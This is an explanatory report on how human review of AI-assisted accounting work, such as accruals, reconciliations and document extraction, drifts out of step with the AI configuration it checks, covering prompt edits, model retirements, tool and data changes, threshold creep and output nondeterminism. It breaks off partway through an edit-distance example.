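# Human review of AI-assisted financial processes: why the checks stop matching the tools, and how to keep them matched

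## What the human review step is and what it is meant to check

Human review of AI-assisted financial work means that a person checks an AI system's output before a company or bank acts on it, or soon afterwards. The output might be a proposed accounting entry, a payment paired with an invoice, a figure taken from a contract, or a recommendation to close an alert about a suspicious transaction. The reviewer compares it with other information, accepts or corrects it, and records the decision. The review step is the point in the process where this happens. The review logic is the set of rules for that step: which items to check, what to compare them with, who does the checking, and what counts as an error.

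Three in four companies now use AI in finance for planning, forecasting and analysis, according to the accounting firm KPMG's *Three out of four companies use AI in their finance departments* (2026), based on a survey of 1,013 executives in 20 countries. These uses inform decisions but don't add entries to the accounts, so the figure is a poor guide to how many companies let AI draft accounting entries. Companies can also buy software that drafts entries, and human review matters more there because an error the reviewer misses goes into the accounts.

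### Preparer, reviewer and approver

The review step is older than AI. At a company that doesn't use AI, a clerk, the preparer, reads a supplier's invoice, picks the account it belongs to and types a journal entry, the record that puts an amount into the accounts. A second person, the reviewer, compares the entry with the invoice, and perhaps also with the purchase order and the delivery note. An approver, who has the authority to commit the company, then releases the entry to the general ledger, the company's master set of accounts. In a small department, one person often both reviews and approves, but the preparer should be someone else.

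Accountants call this segregation of duties. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) gives two reasons for it: two people are less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone, and two people are less likely to make the same error on a transaction. The second reason matters more for AI-assisted work, but it holds only to the extent that the reviewer reaches her view independently. A reviewer who reads the preparer's summary and never opens the invoice will tend to repeat the preparer's errors.

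*AS 2201* (2007), the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard under which US auditors examine companies' financial controls, lists the assertions behind a line in the accounts: existence or occurrence, completeness, valuation or allocation, rights and obligations, and presentation and disclosure. For a recorded cost, the reviewer is checking whether it really arose, whether any other costs are missing, whether the amount is right, whether the company truly owes it, and whether it is under the right heading. Few review steps cover all of these. Comparing an entry with its invoice tests the amount reasonably well but doesn't test completeness, because an invoice that never reached the clerk leaves no entry to compare.

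### Internal control and the COSO framework

Human review is one of many procedures that make up a company's internal control over financial reporting. Management designs these procedures to give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable and follow accounting rules. They are aimed at material misstatements, which are errors or fraud large enough to matter to someone who relies on the statements. The Center for Audit Quality explains that "reasonable" has a legal meaning in the United States, which is as much assurance as a prudent official would want when managing his or her own business. No system gives absolute assurance, because people make mistakes, collude and override controls, and because controls cost money.

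The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 requires US public companies to keep internal accounting controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added an annual assessment of those controls by management, whose results the company publishes, and for most large public companies an audit of the controls by the external auditor. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed exempting more companies from the audit, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026). The SEC estimates that about 60 percent of the companies that now need the audit would no longer need it, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*.

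The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) explains rules that require management to use a suitable control framework for its assessment, rather than criteria of its own. The SEC's leading example is the framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body. Five US associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives formed COSO in 1985 to sponsor a national commission on fraudulent financial reporting, and it continued after the commission ended. COSO issued its *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* in 1992 and revised it in 2013, according to its *Internal Control*.

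The framework is voluntary, but nearly all companies use it. Whitehouse (2016) reported that 96 percent of the companies in one review of annual reports for fiscal 2015 used the 2013 version. That figure is a decade old, but Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* still describes COSO's framework as the one most commonly used to evaluate these controls. The US government's internal control standards also follow it closely, and still do after their 2025 revision, MeriTalk reported.

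COSO divides internal control into five components: the control environment (roughly, an organisation's standards and who answers for what), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. A human review step is a control activity. It is preventive if the reviewer checks an entry before it posts and detective if she checks it afterwards, in which case somebody must reverse any wrong entries she finds.

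In February 2026, COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), which applies its 2013 framework to AI that produces text, images or code. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) stresses that the guidance does not change the framework or add requirements. COSO's guidance is still the closest thing finance departments and their auditors have to a common vocabulary for AI. Its central advice on AI output is to treat it as a set of claims that need validation.

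Banking rules largely govern bank work such as lending decisions and money-laundering checks, and much of that work lies outside internal control over financial reporting. But its review step has the same structure: a system proposes, a person checks, and the bank acts.

### Inside an AI-assisted process

An accrual records a cost that a company has incurred but not yet been billed for, so that the cost lands in the month it belongs to. Companies have to estimate hundreds of these at the end of every month, which makes accruals a natural job for AI. SAP's *Accounting Accruals Agent* analyses past data and accounting policy documents, calculates amounts and gives accountants a filled-in list of entries to review and confirm. The assistant in Oracle's *AI Agent* checks accruals against a company's policy thresholds and lets users mark them for review.

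AI is also commonly used for reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same thing, such as a bank statement and the ledger, and explaining any differences. SAP's *Autonomous Finance* lists reconciliation alongside clearing balances and matching transactions between companies in the same group, and lets users set how much the agents do on their own.

AI also extracts information from documents, such as the supplier, date and amount on an invoice or particular clauses in a contract. COSO describes a legal team whose software looked for clauses that let a party end a supplier contract at will. The software was highly accurate on clean PDF files but much less accurate on scanned faxes, so the team began sending doubtful faxes to a person. Later, the vendor updated the component that turns scanned images into text, and performance dropped. The team found the drop through quarterly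 monitoring and restored the old version within 24 hours. Banks can use the same technique to extract income, debts and collateral values from the payslips, tax returns and appraisals in loan files for a credit officer.

With money-laundering alerts, by contrast, software has already flagged a transaction, and the AI helps to sort the alerts. It may rank them or draft a reason for closing one, and an analyst then closes the alert or escalates it. A wrongly closed alert may never be discovered, whereas a wrong ledger entry may be noticed when the invoice arrives.

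In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer prepares its month-end accruals with an agent, an AI system that carries out several steps towards a goal with little human input. The agent proposes 400 entries a month. A senior accountant checks the 40 entries of $10,000 or more against the purchase orders and signs off on the month. The other 360 post without anyone opening them. Each is under $10,000, but together they could total almost $3.6 million.

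Several separate parts produce the list that she opens:

| Part | What it is | At the invented manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that accompany every request | Accrue only what arrived by month-end; write one entry per purchase order |
| Prompt | The request for one particular run, with its data | Prepare this month's accruals |
| Model version and settings | The release of the language model that writes the answer, with options such as how much the wording may vary | A vendor's model, on the vendor's update schedule |
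| Retrieval | Software that fetches documents or records and places them in the prompt | The accounting policy and each supplier's recent invoices |
| Tools | Other software that the model can use; each request to it is a tool call | A query to the purchasing system for deliveries without an invoice |
| Data mappings | Tables that translate one system's codes into another's | The purchasing category "freight" becomes a ledger account number |
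| Thresholds | Numbers that decide where an item goes | Entries of $10,000 or more go to the reviewer |
| Output | What the run delivers | 400 lines, each with a supplier, amount, account and reason |

The configuration is everything in the table that shapes the output, except the facts of the month's deliveries. The approved configuration is the version that the company tested and designed the review for. COSO wants companies to control prompts, retrieval connections and the rules that transform data as they would the settings of any other financial system. This is difficult partly because the configuration has several owners. At a firm like this one, the controller might own the accounting policy and the IT department the mappings, while an outside vendor owns the model. The reviewer, who sees only the list, owns none of these parts.

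Her procedure still depends on it. She can check accruals against purchase orders because the agent starts from purchase orders. A $10,000 cut-off catches large commitments because the agent writes one entry per order, so a large order produces a large entry. Whoever wrote the procedure knew this about the agent and probably saw no reason to write it down.

The agent has also taken over the preparer's job. The accounting firm BDO's *Reviewing AI in Finance Processes* compares ways of handling an invoice. In one, AI drafts the entry, a preparer reviews and submits it, and a reviewer posts it. Two people have still looked at the entry, and in many cases auditors can treat the process much as they did before. In another, AI both drafts and submits the entry, which makes it the preparer and leaves only one person to check the work. The manufacturer's accruals follow this second arrangement, but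 360 of them have no human reviewer at all. The argument that two people seldom make the same error is much weaker here. Nobody phoned the warehouse, so a reviewer also can't ask the preparer what the warehouse said.

### Forms of review

"A person reviews it" can describe very different amounts of work. The most thorough review is full re-performance, in which the reviewer does the job again from the source records, without looking at the AI output, and compares the results. For the accruals, she would build her own list from delivery records and open orders. She can then find entries the agent left out as well as entries it got wrong, but this takes about as much work as having no agent. When auditors test a control, the PCAOB ranks re-performance above inquiry, observation and the inspection of documents because it ordinarily yields the most evidence.

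In sampling, the reviewer does the same work on only some of the items, and what she can conclude depends on how she picks them. If 20 of the 400 accruals are wrong, a random sample of 40 has about an 88 percent chance of containing at least one of the errors, though she may not recognise it. She can also use the number of errors she finds to roughly estimate how many there are in the accruals she did not open. If she checks the 40 largest accruals instead, she covers more money but learns little about the 360 smaller ones, which may come from other suppliers and be wrong in other ways.

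With an exception queue, the system selects which items a person reviews. COSO gives the example of a reconciliation agent that posts a match automatically only when its confidence score exceeds a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy rule. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a person to decide. This lets reviewers concentrate on the items the system flags. But generative AI can be "confidently wrong", in COSO's words, and a wrong match with a high confidence score is posted without review if it breaks no policy rule.

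Reading for plausibility means judging whether the output seems right without opening the source records. A reviewer who knows the business will question a $4 million freight accrual in a company that spends $40,000 a month on freight, but she will pass one for $38,000 that should have been $31,000. Checking totals for plausibility can also reveal missing entries. COSO describes an accounting team whose AI process accrued expenses from past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stopped recording the monthly accrual, which left no wrong entry to catch. The team noticed the gap in its month-end variance analysis, a comparison of actual figures with expected ones, but late enough to prolong the close and contribute to an adjustment the following month.

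Sign-off is the recorded approval, which can follow any of these forms of review or just a glance. BDO tells controllers to find out whether a review is "substantive or just a sign-off". They cannot tell from the signature alone, especially where there is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking. The manufacturer's procedure mixes several forms of review. The accountant partially re-performs the 40 largest entries, comparing them with the orders but not building her own list. She signs off on all 400 entries, although nobody reviews the other 360.

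### Reliance on the AI's output

The amount of evidence a company needs about the AI itself depends on what the reviewer does with the output. Under COSO's working definition, management relies on AI when it depends on the output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works in practice. In COSO's example of reliance, AI matches journal entries to their supporting documents, and management approves the posting based on the AI output alone. In its example of non-reliance, AI suggests the matches, and the person responsible for the control redoes the matching for all the items or a sample of them and documents the result. When management relies on the AI, COSO expects the same standard of evidence as for any other financial reporting control, including a record of the prompt, configuration and model version. It accepts proportionately less evidence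 when management does not rely on the AI.

An accountant reviewing an AI agent's matches needs to compare them with a record the agent did not supply, such as the orders in the purchasing system. If she reads only the extract the agent attached to each entry, she can confirm that the matches are consistent with the extracts, but not that the extracts are consistent with the orders. Both reviews can look the same on screen, with a list of matches and an approve button.

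The definition is harder to apply to the 360 small accruals. COSO counts re-performance on a sample as non-reliance, and the manufacturer could argue that its 40 entries are such a sample. But the accountant selected them by size, and the company's only evidence about the rest is the agent's own output, which seems hard to call anything but reliance. KPMG describes AI reliance as an emerging topic, and in cases like this one the definition still leaves much to the judgement of management and its auditor.

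### Badly performed and badly matched reviews

When a review misses an error, the PCAOB standard distinguishes two possible faults. A deficiency in operation exists when a properly designed control does not run as designed, or when the person running it lacks the authority or competence to do so well. A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when the control would not meet its objective even if it ran as designed.

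An accountant who is behind schedule and ticks off 40 accruals without opening the orders has performed the review badly. This is a deficiency in operation, and the usual remedies are more time, training, and closer supervision.

A review can fail even when the accountant is careful, if the agent changes. For example, somebody who wants more detailed cost reports edits the system prompt so that the agent writes one entry for each line of a purchase order. An order for six machine parts at $8,000 each used to produce a single $48,000 accrual, which the accountant checked. It now produces six $8,000 accruals, all of which post without her seeing them. Her review list is shorter that month. She opens every order on it, finds every amount correct and signs. She has followed the procedure, but it is badly matched to the process because it fits an agent that wrote one entry per order.

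Under the standard, this is a deficiency in design, although the design was sound when the company approved it and nobody has changed it since. The standard's model audit report warns that "controls may become inadequate because of changes in conditions". A test of whether the accountant did her work would find nothing wrong, because the orders match and the signature is in place. A walkthrough, in which an auditor follows one transaction from its origin into the financial records, might expose the mismatch if it took place after the prompt was edited and happened to follow a split order. Retraining the accountant would not help, because she made no mistake. Somebody has to find out that the prompt changed and then rewrite the procedure.

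## How the process changes while the review procedure stays the same

The manufacturer's review stopped working because nobody rewrote the procedure after someone edited a prompt. Every other part of the configuration can change too, and the person who changes it often works in another department or at another company. COSO warns that models, data and prompts can change quickly, sometimes "without visible notice".

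COSO explains the danger partly through short cases, such as a supplier that switched to quarterly billing and a software update that made scanned contracts harder to read. These are illustrations rather than documented incidents, with no companies or dates named, so they show how a mismatch can arise but not how often one does. Changes to models are better documented because AI providers publish dated notices.

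### Prompt edits

Editing a prompt takes a minute and requires no programming, so a company may not treat the edit as a change to a financial system. At the manufacturer, the person editing the prompt might be a cost analyst who wants to see spending by item and has probably never read the review procedure. The accountant who follows that procedure has never seen the prompt.

For example, before the edit, an order for three pumps at $8,000 each produced one accrual of $24,000. Now it produces three of $8,000, none of which reaches the $10,000 limit, although the review rule has not changed.

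Suppose the 40 entries on the accountant's list used to total $960,000, and 15 of them came from orders like the one for pumps. After the edit, she has 25 entries to check, worth $600,000. The other $360,000 posts in 45 small entries that nobody opens. Total accruals are the same, so comparing this month's total with last month's would not reveal the change, and the accountant may think the shorter list just reflects a quiet month.

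Suppose a buyer had negotiated the pumps down to $6,000 each, but the agent used the old price. Under the old prompt, the accountant would have compared a $24,000 accrual with an $18,000 order and corrected it. Under the new prompt, three entries post, each $2,000 too high.

An edit that makes entries larger can also break the review. If the agent wrote one entry per supplier, more entries would exceed $10,000, so the accountant would review more of the money. But one entry could then cover a dozen orders, and she could no longer compare it with a single purchase order, though she would at least notice that something had changed.

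Testing a prompt edit does not always reveal its side effects. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep answers short. The edit had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one measure, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Accounting is a different task, but an analyst who tests a new prompt on last month's accruals for an afternoon is much less likely to find such a problem.

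### Model updates and retirements

Companies that build a process on a commercial model can use that model only as long as the provider offers it. Anthropic retired eight of its Claude models between January and November 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. The last of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was retired fourteen months after the date in its version name.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, enough for about two month-end closes. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which will shut down on 14 January 2027.

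When Anthropic or OpenAI retires a model, requests to it fail, and the process stops until somebody chooses a replacement. Both providers advise customers to test the new model on their own tasks first. Those tests can show that the new model works, but an IT department could run them without looking at the accountant's review procedure.

When Google retires a model, it often redirects requests to another model instead of letting them fail. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and since 8 October, eight weeks later, it has sent all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. From 15 December, it will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, to Gemini 4 Carbon. Google announced this change two weeks ahead, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices. The two models accept the same request format, "so existing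 integrations keep working". This is convenient for developers, but it also means that no failure prompts anyone to ask whether the review still fits.

Some customers choose to have their model updated automatically. Google Cloud offers model names that always point to the latest stable version. On Google's developer service, the name "gemini-flash-latest" switched to a different model in January 2026 and again in May. A company that used that name and wrote its review procedure at the start of the year would have changed models twice by the end of May.

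Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lets customers choose when their models are upgraded. According to Microsoft's *Working with models*, they can have a model upgraded within two weeks of a new default version, only when the old version retires, or never. If they choose never, the process stops on the retirement date. Customers who don't choose get the upgrade at retirement. The change can be large. A Microsoft notice quoted in *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API* set 31 March 2026 as the retirement date for two versions of GPT-4o, with GPT-5.1 as the automatic replacement. Microsoft rolls out these upgrades region by region, so a multinational's offices could run the same process on different models for a while.

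The accountant is unlikely to receive any of these notices. Microsoft sent the GPT-4o notice to people associated with an Azure subscription, and Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own service. At many companies, those people are in the IT department. If the manufacturer bought its agent from a software company, the notice may go to that company instead. Intermediaries can also drop a model before its developer retires it. The data platform Snowflake planned to drop Claude Opus 4 on 1 May 2026, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, about six weeks before Anthropic retired it.

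A new model can make fewer errors than the old one and still undermine a review, because its errors may occur where the procedure doesn't tell the accountant to look. People who write review procedures draw on the mistakes they saw in testing. If the old model left the amount blank when it could not find a price, the procedure may tell the accountant to look for blanks. If the new model estimates the price instead, that check will miss the estimates. A confidence score of 95 from the new model may also correspond to a different error rate than a 95 from the old one.

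Providers also remove settings. The version of Anthropic's programming interface dated 21 October 2026 no longer includes temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's wording varies between runs. Anthropic advises customers to guide the model through the prompt instead. A company that had used temperature to keep its accrual explanations uniform would have to edit its prompt when it moved to that version.

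### Changes behind the same model name

In August and September 2025, Claude's answers got worse for some customers who had changed nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in the company's own infrastructure.

From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. Some customers had more trouble than these averages suggest, because a user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. For customers who used the model through Amazon's cloud service, the share peaked at 0.18 percent.

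On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Around the same time, a software update exposed a bug that could remove the most likely next word from the model's options.

An accountant would notice Thai characters in a list of accruals. The missing word would be harder to spot, because the model continues with a less likely one, which could be a wrong account name in a fluent sentence. All three faults were also active at the end of August, when many companies were closing their books.

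Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so customers' complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic announced on its status page on 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025). A company could have kept perfect records of its prompts and model versions and found no change in them.

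In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did in Claude Code, to make it respond faster. Anthropic announced the change inside the product and reversed it about a month later, after users complained. The change did not affect software that companies had connected directly to the model. Two teams at one company could therefore have used the same model in the same week and had different experiences, if one used Claude Code and the other used a direct connection.

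These faults and defaults are separate from the ordinary variation in a model's answers, which occurs even when nothing has changed.

### Changed document sources

The manufacturer's agent fetches the accounting policy from a shared folder. When the policy changes, the controller's staff add the new version, and they probably think of this as publishing a document rather than changing the agent. If they leave the old version in the folder, the agent may fetch that one. The accountant knows the new policy and assumes that the agent is applying it. She cannot check this by comparing amounts with purchase orders, because the orders do not show which policy the agent used.

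A source can also go out of date without anyone changing it. In one COSO example, a marketing team used AI to summarise competitors' product launches. One of the team's data suppliers changed its software interface, and the feed stopped updating. The system kept producing summaries, but they left out a major competitor's new product. In another example, a finance team's cash-flow forecast relied on payment terms from an old customer contract. A reviewer who checked either output against the documents the AI had used would have found that it matched them.

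In the quarterly billing case, nobody at the company changed anything. Someone in accounts payable may well have known about the supplier's new schedule without knowing that the accruals depended on it. COSO's fictional team responded by adding alerts for changed billing patterns, limiting unexplained variances, and having the controller review the logic behind the automatic accruals at every close.

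### New or altered tools

IT departments usually decide which other systems an agent can use. A new tool can change both the agent's output and the records the reviewer relies on.

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing department is tired of small mismatches between orders and deliveries. The IT department gives the agent a tool that updates a purchase order when the delivered quantity differs. At month-end, the accountant compares each large accrual with its purchase order, as always, and they match. But the agent may have edited the order before she opened it. She chose the order as evidence because it was independent of the agent, and it may no longer be. If the agent misread a delivery note, the same error could appear in both the order and the accrual.

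Changes to existing tools can be less obvious. The manufacturer's agent queries the purchasing system for deliveries without an invoice. If IT rewrites that query to also exclude deliveries with a partial invoice, the agent will miss some costs, but each entry it writes will still match its order.

Providers change tools too. On 17 September 2026, Google replaced an agent that can work with files and run programs. The old version saved a changed file by rewriting all of it, while the new one replaces selected lines. Google gave customers 18 days before it shut the old version down. Two months later, it began testing a feature that lets a model search a library of tools and load the ones it needs. The tools available to an agent can therefore differ from one request to the next, so a list of the agent's tools that a reviewer received in March may no longer describe any particular run.

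### Changed data formats

COSO also describes a company that used AI to combine shipping data from several carriers into one cost report. One carrier changed the schema (the agreed list of fields) of its data files, and fuel surcharges disappeared from the report.

A shipment with a $1,000 base charge and a $150 fuel surcharge would then appear as $1,000. A reviewer comparing the report with the combined data would find $1,000 in both, and the columns would still add up. She would have to open the carrier's original file or invoice to find the missing $150. The carrier may well have announced the new format to whoever managed the data connection rather than to the reviewer. COSO's fictional company added a nightly check that all the expected fields had arrived.

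The contract-reading case is similar, except that the change was in the text-recognition software. The legal team had designed its manual check of doubtful faxes around the old version. The team restored that version quickly once it found the problem, but a team that checks once a quarter could use bad extractions for almost three months before noticing.

Even a new document layout can cause errors. In another COSO example, a supplier's new contract template worded its discount in an unfamiliar way, and the AI recorded "no discount". A reviewer would probably accept that, since many contracts have none.

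### Thresholds that loosen over time

COSO lists "threshold creep" among the risks of automatic posting. It means a company gradually lets more items through without review. The person who changes the threshold is often the manager responsible for the process, and the reviewers may know about the change or even have asked for it.

A hypothetical reconciliation agent matches 10,000 transactions a month and sends any match with a confidence score below 95 to a person. The team can't review the resulting 1,500 items before the close, so the manager lowers the threshold to 90, which leaves 900. Nothing seems to go wrong, so two quarters later she lowers it to 85, which leaves 500.

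But her evidence that nothing went wrong is weak. The team finds most errors by reviewing items, so when it reviews fewer items it tends to find fewer errors. The monthly count of errors found could fall while the number of errors in the accounts rises. The team tested the process with a threshold of 95, but nobody has tested what gets through at 85. COSO would have several people approve each threshold change and have the company check a sample of items afterwards.

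Mistakes that make an AI flag too many exceptions are easier to notice than mistakes that make it flag too few. COSO describes a company that set a currency conversion incorrectly, so its AI flagged many matches as exceptions. This delayed the month-end close by two days, and the company fixed the problem. A threshold that is too loose makes the close faster, so people have less reason to investigate it.

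A fixed threshold can also let more spending through unreviewed when nobody has changed the agent or the limit. If the manufacturer's purchasing department starts ordering pumps one at a time to save on storage, it will place three $8,000 orders instead of one $24,000 order. Each is under the $10,000 limit, so the accountant will see none of them, just as after the prompt edit.

### Unapproved tools

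Staff can also bring in AI on their own. COSO calls this "shadow AI", meaning AI that people use outside the IT department's formal oversight.

At the manufacturer, a junior accountant might estimate the month's legal fees by pasting several emails into a chatbot. He copies the answer into the usual spreadsheet and sends it to his manager. She believes he read the emails and worked out the figure himself, so she checks his arithmetic and asks whether anything unusual happened. Those checks are reasonable for a colleague whose work she knows, but poor for a chatbot that may have missed an email or invented a fee. She doesn't know she should be making different checks, and if the company has banned such tools, he has a reason not to tell her he used one.

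The tools also change. OpenAI let business customers keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs, which are assistants that users set up with their own instructions, until 3 April 2026. After that, any assistant that relied on GPT-4o needed another model. If a finance team had built one without approval, the company would probably have had no record of it and no test results to compare with the new output. COSO suggests looking for unapproved tools through periodic scans or staff surveys.

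### Separate owners and schedules

Most of these changes are sensible from the point of view of the person who makes them. The analyst gets a better cost report, the IT department replaces a model before it disappears, and the manager finishes the close on time. The trouble is that nobody has the job of asking what each change does to the review. At the manufacturer, ownership might look like this:

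| Part | Owner | When it changes | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Cost analyst | Whenever a report needs more detail | The analyst's own team |
| Model | AI provider | When the provider releases or retires a version | The IT department or software vendor |
| Accounting policy | Controller | After a new rule or an audit finding | Finance staff |
| Purchasing query and data mappings | IT department | During system upgrades | IT and purchasing staff |
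| Review threshold | Accruals manager | When there is too much to review | The reviewers |
| Review procedure | Internal controls team | Once a year, before management's assessment | The reviewers and auditors |

On this schedule, the review procedure is updated once a year, but Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks. Even a company that updates its procedure every January could spend much of the year using a procedure written for a different process.

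COSO recommends first naming an owner for every AI tool and listing in writing who is responsible for assets such as prompts, document collections and data rules. This would help the manufacturer find out who edited the prompt. It might not have prevented the problem, because the analyst could be the prompt's official owner and still not know about the $10,000 limit. COSO's examples of assets that need an owner do not include the review procedure, although it says elsewhere that companies using generative AI will have to revisit their procedures more often. It also wants companies to tell every affected team about a change to a data rule before it takes effect. For that to work, someone has to know that the accountant's review depends on the rule.

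COSO recommends that the people who configure an AI system not approve its output, for the same reason that companies separate preparers from reviewers. An accountant who could edit the agent's prompt could hide her own errors or fraud. But without access to the settings, she is also less likely to notice when they change. She still needs to know that the agent now writes one entry per order line, even if she isn't allowed to edit its prompt.

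## Why the same request can give a different answer

Suppose the manufacturer keeps the prompt, the model, the policy folder, the tools and the $10,000 limit the same for a month, and the accountant runs the agent twice on the same deliveries. The two lists of accruals can still differ. A freight cost might go to a different account, an amount might change, or an entry might appear in only one list.

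### Random sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. If "freight" has a probability of 70 percent and "shipping" 25 percent, about a quarter of runs will continue with "shipping". Each token affects the ones after it, so one different pick can change the rest of the answer.

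The temperature setting controls how random the picks are. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should give the same answer every time. Some providers also accept a seed, a number that fixes the series of random picks. But OpenAI promises only "mostly deterministic" output from a seed, and Microsoft warns that answers can vary even when the seed and the provider's identifier for its server set-up are the same.

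Some newer models don't accept a temperature setting. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 returned an error when sent a request with the temperature at zero. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7, so a finance team could keep requesting temperature zero there without knowing that it had no effect.

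### Batching on the provider's machines

Even at temperature zero, answers vary because of rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,230 and store the result as 1,230. Adding another 4 would again leave 1,230. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and then 1,238, which it would store as 1,240.

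A provider's server processes many customers' requests in batches. To save time, the software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, so the rounding in the calculations for one customer's request depends on how busy the server is. These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. The lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The responses came in 80 different versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 responses gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". More differences followed, and the most common version appeared only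 78 times.

The lab then replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for a test job on a smaller model. *LLM-42* (2026) reported a worse slowdown on shared servers, where a single request for repeatable output slowed the whole batch and cut the server's total output by 56 percent.

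Engineers have since made output repeatable with much less delay. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported repeatable output at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing methods. *BlockLock* (2026) fixed the shape of the batch instead of the arithmetic and reported a delay of 5.4 to 6.9 percent.

A company can use these methods if it runs a downloadable model on its own machines, but if it buys answers from a provider, it has to accept the provider's batching. Companies that run their own models also need to keep using the same serving software. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that one model solved 78.6 percent of a set of school maths problems under one serving program and 74.1 percent under another.

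### The order of retrieved documents

Retrieval software ranks documents by how well they match a query. When two documents tie, their order may depend on arbitrary details, such as which search finished first. The model can then receive a different prompt even though nobody edited anything. If the manufacturer's agent retrieves two invoices with different freight rates from the same supplier, it may favour whichever comes first.

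Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, removed this source of variation by sorting retrieved passages on four criteria, the last two of which only break ties. Their evidence that order matters is mixed. They attribute some of the variation in their earlier runs at temperature zero to passage order, but they report in an appendix that changing the order made no difference.

### The output drift study

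Khatchadourian and Franco, both at IBM, tested whether models give the same output each time they do the same financial task. They gave five models three tasks: answering questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, turning plain-English questions into database queries, and writing short client summaries with a fixed disclaimer. They ran each task on each model 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. The table gives the percentage of identical outputs at temperature zero, then at 0.2.

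| Model | Document questions | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 / 56.3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Granite-3-8B | 100 / 87.5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 / 56.3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3 / 25 | 100 / 100 | 87.5 / 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5 / 12.5 | 12.5 / 31.3 | 12.5 / 12.5 |

At temperature zero, the two smallest models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave identical output every time. GPT-OSS-120B did so in two of 16 runs (12.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 36.0 percent). At temperature 0.2, all five models were more stable on database queries than on document questions. At zero, only Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Medium-2505 were more stable on queries, and the other three scored the same on both tasks. Queries probably vary less because they have fewer reasonable wordings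 than an answer about a bank's risks. The sample queries were also for simple tasks, such as adding up all transactions.

Khatchadourian and Franco's study is too small to support their conclusion that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work and keep larger ones for experiments. Even 16 identical outputs out of 16 are compatible with a true rate as low as 80.6 percent. They also tested only one or two models of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from other differences between the models.

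Later results are evidence against model size as the explanation. In an outside replication described in IBM's *Output Drift in Financial LLMs Workshop*, Gemma2-9B gave the same answer every time, but the smaller Mistral-7B did so on only 33 percent of document questions. Khatchadourian (2026) reports in *Replayable Financial Agents* that a small Qwen model, run eight times at temperature zero on each of 50 data-quality problems, varied in its decision on three. Khatchadourian and Franco suggest that the variation in GPT-OSS-120B comes with an architecture of that scale, but Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation from a model almost twice as large by changing only the arithmetic.

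### Measuring how far two answers differ

To compare two outputs, Khatchadourian and Franco use the normalised edit distance:

d(s₁, s₂) = ED(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

ED is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and |s| is the length of text s in characters. Identical texts score 0, and texts with nothing in common score 1.

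Take three versions of an accrual:

- A: "Accrue $31,000 for freight"
- B: "Accrue $38,000 for freight"
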